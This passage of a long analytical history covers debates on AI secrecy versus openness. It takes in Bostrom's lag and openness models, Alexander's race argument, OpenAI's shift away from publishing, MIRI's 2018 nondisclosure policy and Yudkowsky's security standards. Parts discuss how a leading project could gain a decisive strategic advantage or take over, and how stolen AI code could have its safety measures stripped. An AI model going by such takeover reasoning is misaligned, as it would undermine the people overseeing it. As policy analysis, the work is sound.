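One reader objected that a project could take over by stealing wealth faster than the rest of the world created it. Christiano replied that the project would have to be better at theft than everyone else, and that AI looked better suited to production than to war. He thought governments were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious consequences.

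Christiano considered one other way for a small company to become dominant. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the world's most valuable resource, a company with 0.01 per cent of all resources could end up with 90 per cent. He thought this fairly unlikely, because it would happen only if hardly anyone saw the change coming. If he was right, a leader taking this route would have to hide the value of its work as well as its methods. A company that sells its AI while developing it can keep its code secret, but it can hardly stop others from noticing how valuable the AI is.

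Later versions of this view regularly include theft. Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrased one, whose supporters often cite Christiano, in which trade and "technology stealing" spread growth among many projects, so the leader is never far ahead.

Grace questioned what happens before the crossover. She observed that most of an AI's improvement in that period comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In Bostrom's example, the six-month gap might therefore shrink during the nine months before the crossover, because the follower can use the same outside research.

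The strength of this objection depends on where the leader's progress comes from. In Bostrom's account, the effort before the crossover comes partly from the project's own staff. He argued that they could contribute more than everyone outside, because most outside researchers are not working on that particular system. For instance, the Manhattan Project gathered a large share of the world's best physicists in one place. If the leader's staff make most of the advances and keep them secret, the follower does not benefit. If the leader mainly combines published research with faster chips that anyone can buy, Grace is right and good security would protect only a small part of its lead.

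Secrecy may also slow the leader down. Bostrom noted that public success would attract more outside effort to AI, some of which the leader could use and some of which would go to its competitors. A project that hides its success has fewer rivals but gives up this help.

Grace also doubted that a project would face a difficult choice between selling its technology and hoarding it, because she expected one option to be obviously better in the circumstances. She thought the inventor of writing, for example, should probably not have kept it secret in the hope of seizing power. If a company sold versions of its AI to many organisations, the AI might do most of the world's work while those organisations kept pursuing different goals. The company would then have no decisive strategic advantage, however capable its AI was.

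### What Bostrom assumed about keeping secrets

The lags in Bostrom's table already reflect the effect of spying. Anyone who uses them to predict the gap between AI projects therefore assumes that theft will close about as much of the gap as it did in those earlier cases. This is doubtful if a thief can take the whole AI, a danger that Bostrom mentioned in his note on seed AI but did not allow for when he estimated the lag.

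Bostrom also assumed that a project could hide a takeoff for months. His main example of a large secret project was the Manhattan Project, which took place during a war. He acknowledged in a note that many governments might struggle to organise such an intensive and secretive effort in peacetime. The United States hid the Manhattan Project from the public, but not from Soviet intelligence.

Bostrom discussed security most explicitly when writing about an international project to build superintelligence. Countries might hesitate to join because other members could secretly pass what they learned to projects at home. Larks thought this danger was greater for AI than for nuclear technology, because a country that cheats on a nuclear partnership still has to build its own reactors and obtain its own fissile material, while one that cheats on an AI partnership might need only to steal some thumb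 drives.

To prevent this, Bostrom suggested that the scientists might have to live in physical isolation and communicate with the outside world through a single, carefully checked channel. He thought such security might be almost impossible at the time, though lie detection and better surveillance could make it feasible later in the century. He did not apply the same standard to a company or state working alone, although it would have the same secrets to protect. He wrote only that a leader far enough ahead might be able to stop its leaks, and did not explain how a leader with a lead of only a few months would keep its secrets until it got that far ahead.

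The evidence needed to judge these assumptions was largely missing. Grace listed how well secrecy works as projects grow as a topic for further research, and suggested studying the Manhattan Project, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, and Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects.

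## 2015 to 2017: Should AI research be open or secret?

*Superintelligence* left it uncertain whether a leading project could keep its work secret. In December 2015 a new non-profit laboratory, OpenAI, announced that it would mostly work in the open. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original wording seems to have been slightly more cautious, since MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day, quotes the sentence as ending "as is possible safely".

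Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would have a superpower that others lacked. Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr Evil. Altman replied that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single dominant AI if Dr Evil got hold of it. Hanson had argued similarly in 2008 that leaks keep one competitor from dominating, and OpenAI proposed to prevent such dominance deliberately by spreading AI widely.

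### Alexander's objection

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied six days after the launch in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought Dr Evil was the wrong villain, because it would already be better than he expected if anyone at all could control the first superintelligence. He instead imagined a race between Dr Good, who will test an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first.

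Dr Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves years. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr Good and give that team an advantage. But if Dr Good's team publishes its findings while it is still testing, Dr Amoral can download the plans, run them on a supercomputer and finish first. Full openness therefore lets the least careful person with enough hardware decide how fast AI advances.

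The argument assumes that AI goes from well below human ability to well above it very quickly, and that controlling it is hard. Alexander granted that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. Even then, he thought monopoly was a mild danger compared with extinction. He noted that Microsoft once seemed about to take over computing, but Apple and Google outcompeted it, and pirates put each new version of Windows online within days. He also pointed out that the United States was for a time the only country with nuclear weapons, until it let the Russians steal the plans, and that the world had survived.

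In these examples theft limits a monopoly, but Alexander's alternative to openness requires Dr Good to keep secrets from Dr Amoral. Windows is easy to pirate because anyone can buy a copy. The plans for the atomic bomb were secret and spies still took them, so Dr Amoral might be able to take Dr Good's research too. Refusing to publish would then delay Dr Amoral, but perhaps not for long enough for Dr Good to finish testing.

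In a later post on his newsletter Astral Codex Ten, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander writes that he and other critics did not know at the time how much computing power and training would matter, and assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak. If so, anyone with an open model could have been their own leading laboratory. In practice, they can use such a model but can't do much to improve it.

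Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness. Krakovna also thought that fear of concentrated power was justified. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had supported a petition for transparent AI development, described two kinds of criticism in *Transparent AGI* (2016), on The Multiverse According to Ben. Some readers were alarmed by the idea of giving the public designs for powerful AI. Others thought openness would make little difference, because big companies would buy any small developer that made an important advance. Goertzel answered that some developers are already rich and don't need to sell.

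### How openness tightens a race

Bostrom first released his paper on openness as a technical report in 2016. To his knowledge, it was the first academic work on the question. He defined openness as releasing all relevant source code as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He treated it as a matter of degree. Even the most open laboratories of the time could have gone further, for example by leaving webcams and microphones on so that outsiders could listen to research conversations.

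Bostrom thought nearly any increase in openness would do good in the short run, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. For the long run, he asked how openness would affect the control problem and what he called the political problem, which was how to get the people AI makes powerful to use it for the common good.

Openness might make the control problem harder by speeding AI up and leaving less time to prepare. Safety research would also gain less than other research from general openness, because most of it would be open anyway. But Bostrom expected this effect to be modest. He gave more weight to how openness affects the gaps between developers. If everybody has the same algorithms, who is ahead depends on computing power and data, and more developers can get close to the front.

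A leader in that position may be unable to pause for the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. The number of rivals close behind also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is willing is 19 per cent with two such rivals and 88 per cent with twenty. Bostrom added that a larger group would also find it harder to agree on restraint.

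A close race also makes it harder for a developer to use a safe system that performs worse. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept that handicap for a while and use the time to find a safety method without the slowdown or to arrange an international agreement against unsafe systems, but one with rivals just behind it would lose its place. Using a lead this way differs from pausing, because the project keeps working and may need its advantage in computing power as much as its advantage in time.

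If algorithms are open, influence over AI follows wealth and existing power more closely. Money buys computing power, many countries have some, and governments can partly control it, whereas one small group might find a decisive algorithm by luck. Bostrom therefore thought that people who would rather have existing governments and elites in charge than a successful AI laboratory might favour openness. But openness could instead help a small team if computing power were already plentiful and AI lacked only one more idea, because the team could then supply that idea and win.

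### What openness offers in return

The main political benefit of openness, and the one Musk had in mind, is that a small group is less likely to seize all the gains. But openness also makes a singleton less likely, which Bostrom counted as a possible drawback. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, a world with many independent powers may be unable to prevent a catastrophe. His example was an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and very expensive to protect against.

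Bostrom was sceptical of Altman's idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that lived alongside them, so competing AIs might still harm people. Open development could also leave different laboratories with near copies of the same system, which might all share one flaw. If having several AIs that balance each other did help, a single developer could build them and make sure they were evenly matched.

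Bostrom found the case for outside scrutiny more convincing. Secrecy keeps outsiders from improving both an AI's safety and its capability, so it is not obvious that safety loses more. He suggested that safety might lose more, because developers can fool themselves about it more easily than about capability, which they can test all the time. Outsiders may also care more about the public good. Outside contributors might dilute the standards of an unusually careful group, but Bostrom warned that most groups would consider themselves unusually careful whether or not they were.

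Openness can also build trust. If developers expect to share in the benefits of AI even when a rival finishes first, they have less reason to put speed before safety. In the 2013 race model, this corresponds to lower enmity, but publishing code also narrows the gap between rivals.

Different kinds of openness have these effects, and a project can choose which kinds to adopt. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. He also welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance, which builds trust and helps projects whose aims appeal to many people. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may make rivals race harder. He worried most about openness about science and code, at least near the end of the race.

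A project can therefore get most of the safety and trust benefits of openness without giving away what makes its AI powerful. Outside experts could examine its safety methods and plans while it kept its algorithms private. This may be hard in practice, because a method for controlling a particular system can reveal a good deal about how that system works.

### A model that counts ideas

In a footnote Bostrom gives a small model of why closed research favours large groups. He calls it too simple to be realistic, but it is useful for working out what leaks might do. Building an AI takes k key ideas. Each idea comes to each researcher at a rate r per year, independently of the others. After y years, the probability that a lone researcher has any particular idea is

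p = 1 − e^(−ry)

and the probability of having all k is p^k. In a group of n researchers who share everything with each other and nothing with outsiders, the corresponding probability for one idea is

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

so the group is (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to have built an AI by then.

If r = 0.1, a researcher working alone waits ten years on average for any given idea. Over 10 years, the lone researcher's chance of having that idea, p, is 0.63, and the chance for a group of ten, q, is 0.99995. If an AI needs five ideas, the lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of getting them all and the group is almost certain to, so the group is about 10 times as likely to succeed. If it needs ten ideas, the lone researcher's chance falls to 1 per cent and the group is about 100 times as likely to succeed.

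The advantage comes from pooling ideas as well as from having more researchers. If the same ten researchers each worked alone on the ten-idea AI, the chance that any of them would succeed within 10 years would be only about 10 per cent.

Bostrom did not include leaks in the model, but they are easy to add. If some of the group's ideas reach the lone researcher early in the 10 years, the researcher has to find only the rest independently. The group is still almost certain to succeed, so the table gives the lone researcher's chance of success and the ratio of the group's chance to it.

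| Ideas that leak | Outsider's chance if 5 are needed | Group's advantage | Outsider's chance if 10 are needed | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.9 times | 1% | 98 times |
| 1 | 16% | 6.3 times | 1.6% | 62 times |
| 3 | 40% | 2.5 times | 4% | 25 times |
| 5 | Almost 100% | None | 10% | 9.9 times |

Each leak cuts the advantage by 37 per cent, whichever idea is leaked. A group whose AI depends on ten ideas can lose five of them and still be as far ahead as a group that needs only five and loses none. This supports the earlier point that a project is safer from a single disloyal employee when its success depends on many insights.

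The group's advantage depends heavily on the period. Over one year instead of ten, the group has a 10 per cent chance of finding all five ideas, and the lone researcher has less than one chance in 100,000. If four of the five are already public, the group's chance of finding the last within a year is 63 per cent and the lone researcher's is almost 10 per cent, so the group's advantage is smaller than its advantage in numbers. Bostrom argued more generally that a group's chance of winning rises faster than its size in closed research, but roughly in proportion to its size if everyone shares a body of ideas and only the last is missing.

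Real rivals are seldom lone researchers, and between large groups the model says more about time than about who can succeed at all. The average time a group needs to find all k ideas is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/k) / (rn)

The group of ten would take an average of 2.3 years to find five ideas, and a rival group of five would take 4.6 years, so the larger group's average lead is 2.3 years. If every idea reaches the rival three months after the larger group finds it, the lead shrinks to at most three months, plus any extra time the rival needs to apply the ideas.

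The model leaves out that extra time, along with computing power and data, so someone in the model who has all the ideas has an AI at once. This is close to the picture of leakable algorithms that Alexander later said he had assumed.

### Opening first and closing later

Bostrom considered whether a project could start open, to get the early benefits of openness, and stop publishing later, to avoid the dangers. He argued that if AI that could escape control is still far off, anything a laboratory publishes now would have spread by the final stage anyway.

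His main objection was that this would weaken one of the best reasons for openness. A laboratory that can close whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI, and its rivals have no reason to trust it more. He also suggested that early openness might become hard to reverse, because of a culture of publishing or commitments that a developer cannot easily escape. That would make the promise believable but prevent the laboratory from closing when it needed to. In a note, he added that it may be easier to go from closed to open than the reverse, in which case a laboratory that starts open gives up a valuable option.

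The plan assumes that secrets spread over the years whatever a laboratory does, and that the laboratory can still keep new ones for the last few months. These assumptions are compatible, but the second is demanding. If a secret has an even chance of leaking every two years, it has only a 3 per cent chance of still being safe after ten, so a laboratory loses little by publishing it at the start. Over six months, any one secret has an 84 per cent chance of staying safe, but the chance that five separate secrets all do is 42 per cent. A rival that learns one of the five still lacks the other four, so a leak need not ruin the plan, but the laboratory can't count on keeping everything secret.

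A laboratory that has been open for years may also find it harder than others to keep secrets. Bostrom observed that able researchers, especially young ones, prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. An open laboratory can use this to recruit, but some of the people who joined partly for the freedom to publish may leave when it becomes secretive, and they will take what they know with them. The laboratory would also have to restrict access to its code and end the informal conversations with outsiders that it had encouraged. Bostrom remarked in another context that trying to keep something secret sometimes draws more attention to it, and a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing might well attract such attention.

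The paper offers very little on how to make this change. It treats the spread of technology mainly as something developers choose, by publishing or releasing code, although it mentions that ideas also move with staff. It does not discuss what happens if a laboratory keeps its work secret and a rival steals it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had thought that an international project might have to isolate its scientists physically to prevent leaks. A company that had just stopped posting its research online would have much weaker security than that.

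### OpenAI's own change of course

OpenAI's founders had private doubts about openness from the start. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a plan that Altman sent Musk in June 2015, in which he expected an "ongoing conversation" about which work to make open-source. In November, three weeks before the launch, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

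On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's competing AI laboratory, DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for counter-arguments, according to a court exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised Alexander's argument fairly and did not dispute it. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

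This is the plan Bostrom examined, and recruitment is one of the private benefits of openness he listed. OpenAI adopted the plan in principle three weeks after the launch and did not entirely hide it. When *Wired* asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, drafted an answer saying that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. By the time it had 60 staff, OpenAI promised on its mission page not to keep information private for private benefit, but said it expected to have formal processes for keeping some technologies private on safety grounds. Open Philanthropy (2017), a foundation that gave OpenAI a grant, wrote that it had disagreed with the emphasis at the launch on distributing AI broadly, because institutions might need to keep some major breakthroughs secure.

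The emails also show the founders changing their minds about what a rival would need. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that large computing clusters were less important. By June 2017 he attributed 95 per cent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He explained that university laboratories could once compete with Google, but that a competitive cluster now had to be 10 to 100 times larger than before. If he was right, publishing mainly helped the few organisations that could afford such clusters.

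In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to train simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, argued that a well-equipped company could re-implement any published algorithm almost immediately. He added that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept doing its research openly, it might be helping Google "for free". Bostrom had predicted that openness would shift the advantage to whoever had the most computing power, which gave a small laboratory trying to be a counterweight to Google a reason to stop working openly.

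Musk also raised the risk of theft. On 21 July 2017 he sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and outlined a path from non-profit to a for-profit company that also made hardware, and eventually, at an unknown date, to a government project. No security measures are mentioned in the visible part of the exchange, but the founders were treating diffusion as something a determined state could force on them, which Bostrom's openness paper did not do.

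In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter setting out its principles. OpenAI still published most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This is close to the division Bostrom recommended. The Charter does not explain whether "security" refers to misuse, theft or both. A few months later MIRI went further by making secrecy its default. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2.

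The Charter also tries to deal with the race by committing OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI would need to know a good deal about the progress of rivals that might also have stopped publishing by then.

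Bostrom's worry that promises could be reversed later became the subject of a legal dispute. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had in effect become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing the exchange with Sutskever as evidence that Musk had known the mission did not require it to open-source its most advanced AI. The quotation in the main text of its post stops just before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was useful for recruitment. Asked in 2025 about releasing model weights, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it was not their highest priority (quoted in Willison, 2025).

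## 2018: MIRI decides to keep its research private

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said only that it expected to publish less in future. MIRI (2018), a much smaller organisation, went further that November and announced that most of its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The announcement appeared under the name of Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, though other staff wrote parts of it.

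MIRI's stated aim was to understand AI well enough to tell future developers how to make it safe. It was therefore protecting ideas rather than a finished system, and it worried that those ideas might help less careful developers.

The policy mattered most for a research programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Deep learning systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's weights to reduce its errors. The resulting networks work well but are hard to interpret. MIRI was looking for a different foundation that would be easier to understand and to align, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. It was writing software to test its ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and did not plan to release the technical details any time soon. MIRI also continued an older line of mathematical research and still published some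 of it.

### Why MIRI closed its research

Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused him at ten, as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts later mathematicians had worked out. He thought people were still confused in this way about what it would mean to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

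He gave five reasons for keeping the results private:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk.
- Its half-formed ideas would not be of much use to outsiders.
- Researchers would make faster progress if they did not have to write up their work or justify their intuitions to a wide audience.
- They would think more freely if they did not have to worry that an idea might help somebody build more powerful AI.
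- Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to deal with it before publishing the idea than before mentioning it to a colleague.

Most of these reasons are about working faster, so the policy could pay off even if nobody outside MIRI ever wanted its secrets.

Soares explained why early results were of little use to others by comparing them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of observations on electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed Faraday's intuitions in three lines of mathematics, so most scientists could ignore the notebooks and wait for the equations. MIRI's work was at best still at the notebook stage. Engineers had no use, for example, for logical induction, MIRI's method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not yet proved or disproved.

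The comparison also suggests that if MIRI's research went well, its results would become easier to steal as they became worth stealing. Notebooks that few people can follow are fairly safe even if they leak, but three lines of equations are as easy to steal as the single page of insights that Hanson imagined in 1998.

### Could research on safety speed up AI?

Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain why MIRI could not simply publish its safety research and keep everything else private.

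Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with a range instead of a single number. For example, the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1 is between about 1.97 and 2.03. This tells the user how large the rounding errors could be, but it does not make computers any faster. If MIRI's discoveries turned out to be like this, they would make AI safer without making it more powerful, and MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

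Probability theory is different. It was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms, even though it cannot classify pictures of cats by itself and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. A theory of how to build AI that people can align might likewise lead to new ways to build powerful AI, perhaps many years later. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

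Soares granted that this danger was smaller if artificial general intelligence was close. If existing deep learning methods were nearly enough to build it, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how developers did so. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if there was very little.

The argument shows that safety research could speed up AI, but not how likely this is. Almost any foundational research might have unexpected uses, so the same reasoning would justify keeping a great deal of science secret. Bostrom had favoured openness about safety methods as long as they did not reveal too much else. MIRI in effect assumed that its own work normally would.

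### Closed rooms

The reason that most surprised one early reader was psychological. Soares wrote that many MIRI researchers, himself included, flinched away from ideas whose consequences they had not had time to think through, and so avoided a wide area that might contain most of the insights they were looking for. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed further at retreats or in designated rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared without a long and irritating process.

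He also thought privacy helped people concentrate. Early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they do not have to keep translating new ideas into language that others already use. Many start-up founders say something similar about working in secret.

Soares based all this on what researchers said about their own thinking, and did not compare how much useful work they produced when their research was open and when it was private. Still, the effect is not peculiar to MIRI. A reader described a parallel problem in biosecurity in the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post on the forum LessWrong that linked to the announcement. The reader said that people in that field avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain threats, in case they give somebody the idea, and that keeping what they think separate from what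 they say has a real drawback.

This benefit depends only on researchers believing that their conversations are private. If a spy copied MIRI's notes without anyone noticing, its researchers would go on thinking just as freely. But the theft would do more harm than before, because researchers no longer had to consider whether an idea was dangerous before sharing it with colleagues, and MIRI's files would presumably contain more ideas that nobody had checked for danger.

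### What MIRI expected to lose

MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. Attracting and assessing new researchers would be harder, because there would be fewer chances to try working together. Outside researchers would not get MIRI's insights in time to build on them, and visitors and distant colleagues could give it less feedback. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved their money. Keeping secrets would also take administrative effort and strain relationships. Soares planned to work hard at recruitment and was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, but he expected MIRI to suffer the other drawbacks in full.

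Those drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money, and it thought other organisations were now doing enough to persuade people that AI was dangerous. Soares wrote that MIRI was better suited to working directly on the central research problems.

The decision also had drawbacks for people outside MIRI. One commenter under Bensinger's link, who planned to write a dissertation on related problems, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had, but understood the decision. Another pointed out that whoever eventually made the breakthroughs might not yet be a researcher, and that a bright student who could read MIRI's current work might join in five years having already thought along the right lines. This commenter suggested putting even rough notes online once MIRI understood an area well enough to be confident that it was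 safe.

A third commenter made an argument that can support separate, private teams. NASA sometimes has three teams write the same software independently and takes a majority vote among the results, since the three are unlikely to contain the same bug. Several AI safety teams working separately might likewise avoid all making the same fatal mistake. But somebody eventually has to compare their results, which is impossible while those results are secret.

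### The bet on secrecy

The policy could stop dangerous ideas from spreading only if MIRI's ideas mattered, others would not soon find them, and a small nonprofit could keep them secret. Soares argued at length that the ideas might matter. He mentioned briefly that the longer MIRI waited to publish, the more likely others were to waste effort rediscovering the same things. He did not discuss spies or theft.

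Let R be the time until somebody else discovers an idea independently, and L the time until it leaks or somebody steals it. Secrecy then delays its spread by

the smaller of R and L

If R is eight years and L is two, MIRI gains two years, and better security could add up to six more. If R is only one year, keeping the idea from leaking for longer than a year adds nothing.

R may have been long for the 2017 programme, because most of the field was improving gradient descent and few people were looking for a replacement. But the same focus also reduced the value of secrecy, because companies that had invested heavily in deep learning would probably have ignored a half-finished alternative even if MIRI had posted it online.

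L depends partly on how many people know the secret. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that each person who knows it has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in any given year, by accident or on purpose. If fifteen people know it, the chance that it gets out within five years is

1 − 0.99^(15 × 5) ≈ 53 per cent

If only three people know it, the chance is 14 per cent. An organisation can therefore keep secrets much better by hiding them from most of its staff, but those staff are the people most likely to improve the ideas.

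MIRI wanted to be able to choose later who should see its results, and Soares mentioned other closed safety groups and projects committed to the common good as possible recipients. Every group that received a result would add people who could leak it. It was also unclear whether any suitable project existed, and Soares's colleague Yudkowsky had recently concluded that none did.

### Yudkowsky's standards for a secure project

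Yudkowsky had considered theft a year before the announcement. In November 2017, an AI researcher asked him what a good AI project would look like. He replied with a list of requirements in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which became public in 2022.

Yudkowsky wrote that a good project needs leaders who can be trusted with control of the AI, a commitment to the common good, and a deep understanding of how hard alignment is. It also needs closed research, strong security and enough resources to stay ahead. Closed research means that the project's own people do not publish or pass on its ideas, while security prevents outsiders from taking them. Yudkowsky gave Russian intelligence agencies as an example of who might try. MIRI's announcement was almost entirely about closed research.

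For each requirement he described several levels. The table summarises the lower three for the requirements that bear most directly on a lead.

| Requirement | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed research | Staff accept that some colleagues want to keep secrets, and researchers can avoid publishing at moderate personal cost | A group inside the project understands why secrecy is essential and keeps its work from everyone else, with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
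| Security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | A little brother could not steal the work; the project encrypts its files, and the closed group signs confidentiality agreements | A major government could not steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | The project can reach an unusual goal at least a year before the rest of the field, unless DeepMind tries first | A two-year lead over everyone, which rivals might not be able to close even if they tried |

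Adequate security would require every project member to pass the kind of screening governments use for security clearances. The AI's code would run in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks, instead of on Amazon's cloud computing service.

Yudkowsky based these standards on the course of events he thought most likely, in which a project would have to spend at least a year with its AI before it could safely use the AI to prevent others from destroying the world. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safety measures, run it at full power and cause a catastrophe. He thought disaster was certain if the code leaked to the public. He also thought it extremely likely if the code leaked to several intelligence agencies or groups of commercial spies, because each would fear the others and at least one government would get the argument about alignment wrong.

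He expected a leak of the key ideas to be almost as bad. He thought somebody with those ideas could build a dangerous AI with about 10 per cent of the work that the careful project needed. If the careful project needed 1,000 researcher-years, for example, the thief would need 100, which would take a team of 50 two years or a team of 200 six months. A one-year lead might therefore survive theft by a small group but not by a large company or state.

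The security standard is modest for a danger of that size, since a government willing to make an unusual effort might still succeed, and the project might only find out afterwards. Yudkowsky's highest level was military-grade security, but he did not see how to get it without making things worse. Only states can provide such security, and he doubted that any organisation able to deploy that kind of force would be trustworthy enough to control the project. Bostrom had imagined isolating the scientists on an international project, whose member governments could have provided the guards, whereas Yudkowsky's ideal project would have to protect itself from governments without their help.

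He also warned that merging two projects lowers both to the weaker one's security standard. If one screens its staff and the other only has them sign confidentiality agreements, the combined project has unscreened staff. This complicates the 2013 race model's advice that teams should merge, because a merger removes a competitor but may also expose the more secure team's secrets.

No existing project came close to meeting the standards. Yudkowsky wrote that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had "literally zero projects they can join". He considered DeepMind the obvious candidate for an adequate lead, because it had tools it had not shared and many excellent people. But he thought it would have to publish less to keep its advantage. He guessed that it might be possible to save the world if DeepMind also created a closed group with adequate security, trustworthy leaders and a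 real understanding of alignment.

He placed OpenAI further behind on several requirements. He thought its safety research was significantly better than DeepMind's but still did not apply to the AI he was worried about. He gave it the lowest rating for resources, and only if it met the other five requirements adequately. He blamed Musk for starting a fashion for openness and an arms race just as Demis Hassabis was trying to build a large lead. He acknowledged that he was judging the laboratories from outside.

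### How the private research turned out

In its review of 2018, MIRI reported steady and significant progress on the new programme, though much slower than it would have liked. The policy also made MIRI's progress harder for outsiders to judge. At the start of the year Scott Garrabrant, who led the older mathematical research, had predicted scores for MIRI's progress in five areas. The published results fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. But MIRI had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant had expected, and it warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose.

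MIRI seems to have had less trouble raising money and hiring than it had feared. It raised about $5.1 million in 2018, 12 per cent less than in 2017. But it announced the policy only in the last six weeks of 2018, and it attributed the fall mainly to an exceptional number of cryptocurrency donations the year before. By late 2020 it had received about $6.4 million that year, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. It had planned to hire about ten researchers in two years, and by December 2019 it had hired eight and was expecting a ninth. It might have raised or hired more if it had published, but it could clearly still do both while keeping its research private.

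In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. It had moved too slowly for a field that he thought had a deadline. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the programme and others turned to something new.

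In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI said it was scaling the programme back and looking for approaches with better odds. Most of its other research also remained private by default, and MIRI noted that its published work was not representative of the whole. Its public work that year included new mathematical frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning when the truth may lie outside all the hypotheses a reasoner can consider.

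The failure is hard to interpret because the results are still mostly unpublished. If they had been published, an outside mathematician might have found an error in the theory within months, or might have found nothing useful to say. The brief description fits both the view that the ideas were worthless and the view that they were promising but premature. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether secrecy sped up the research, as Soares had expected.

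It is even weaker evidence about whether MIRI could have kept an important secret. Rivals have little reason to steal from a programme that stalls, and a careful thief would not have announced a success. MIRI's ideas did not visibly speed up AI, but this could be because MIRI kept them private or because they would not have helped anyone. Testing MIRI's secrecy would require a result that rivals knew about and wanted.

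### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that MIRI became very secretive about its research while she was there, after its leaders came to expect powerful AI sooner. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organisation with close ties to MIRI.) Many researchers were working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She and others were told not to ask colleagues what they were working on, since someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to discuss their work with an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

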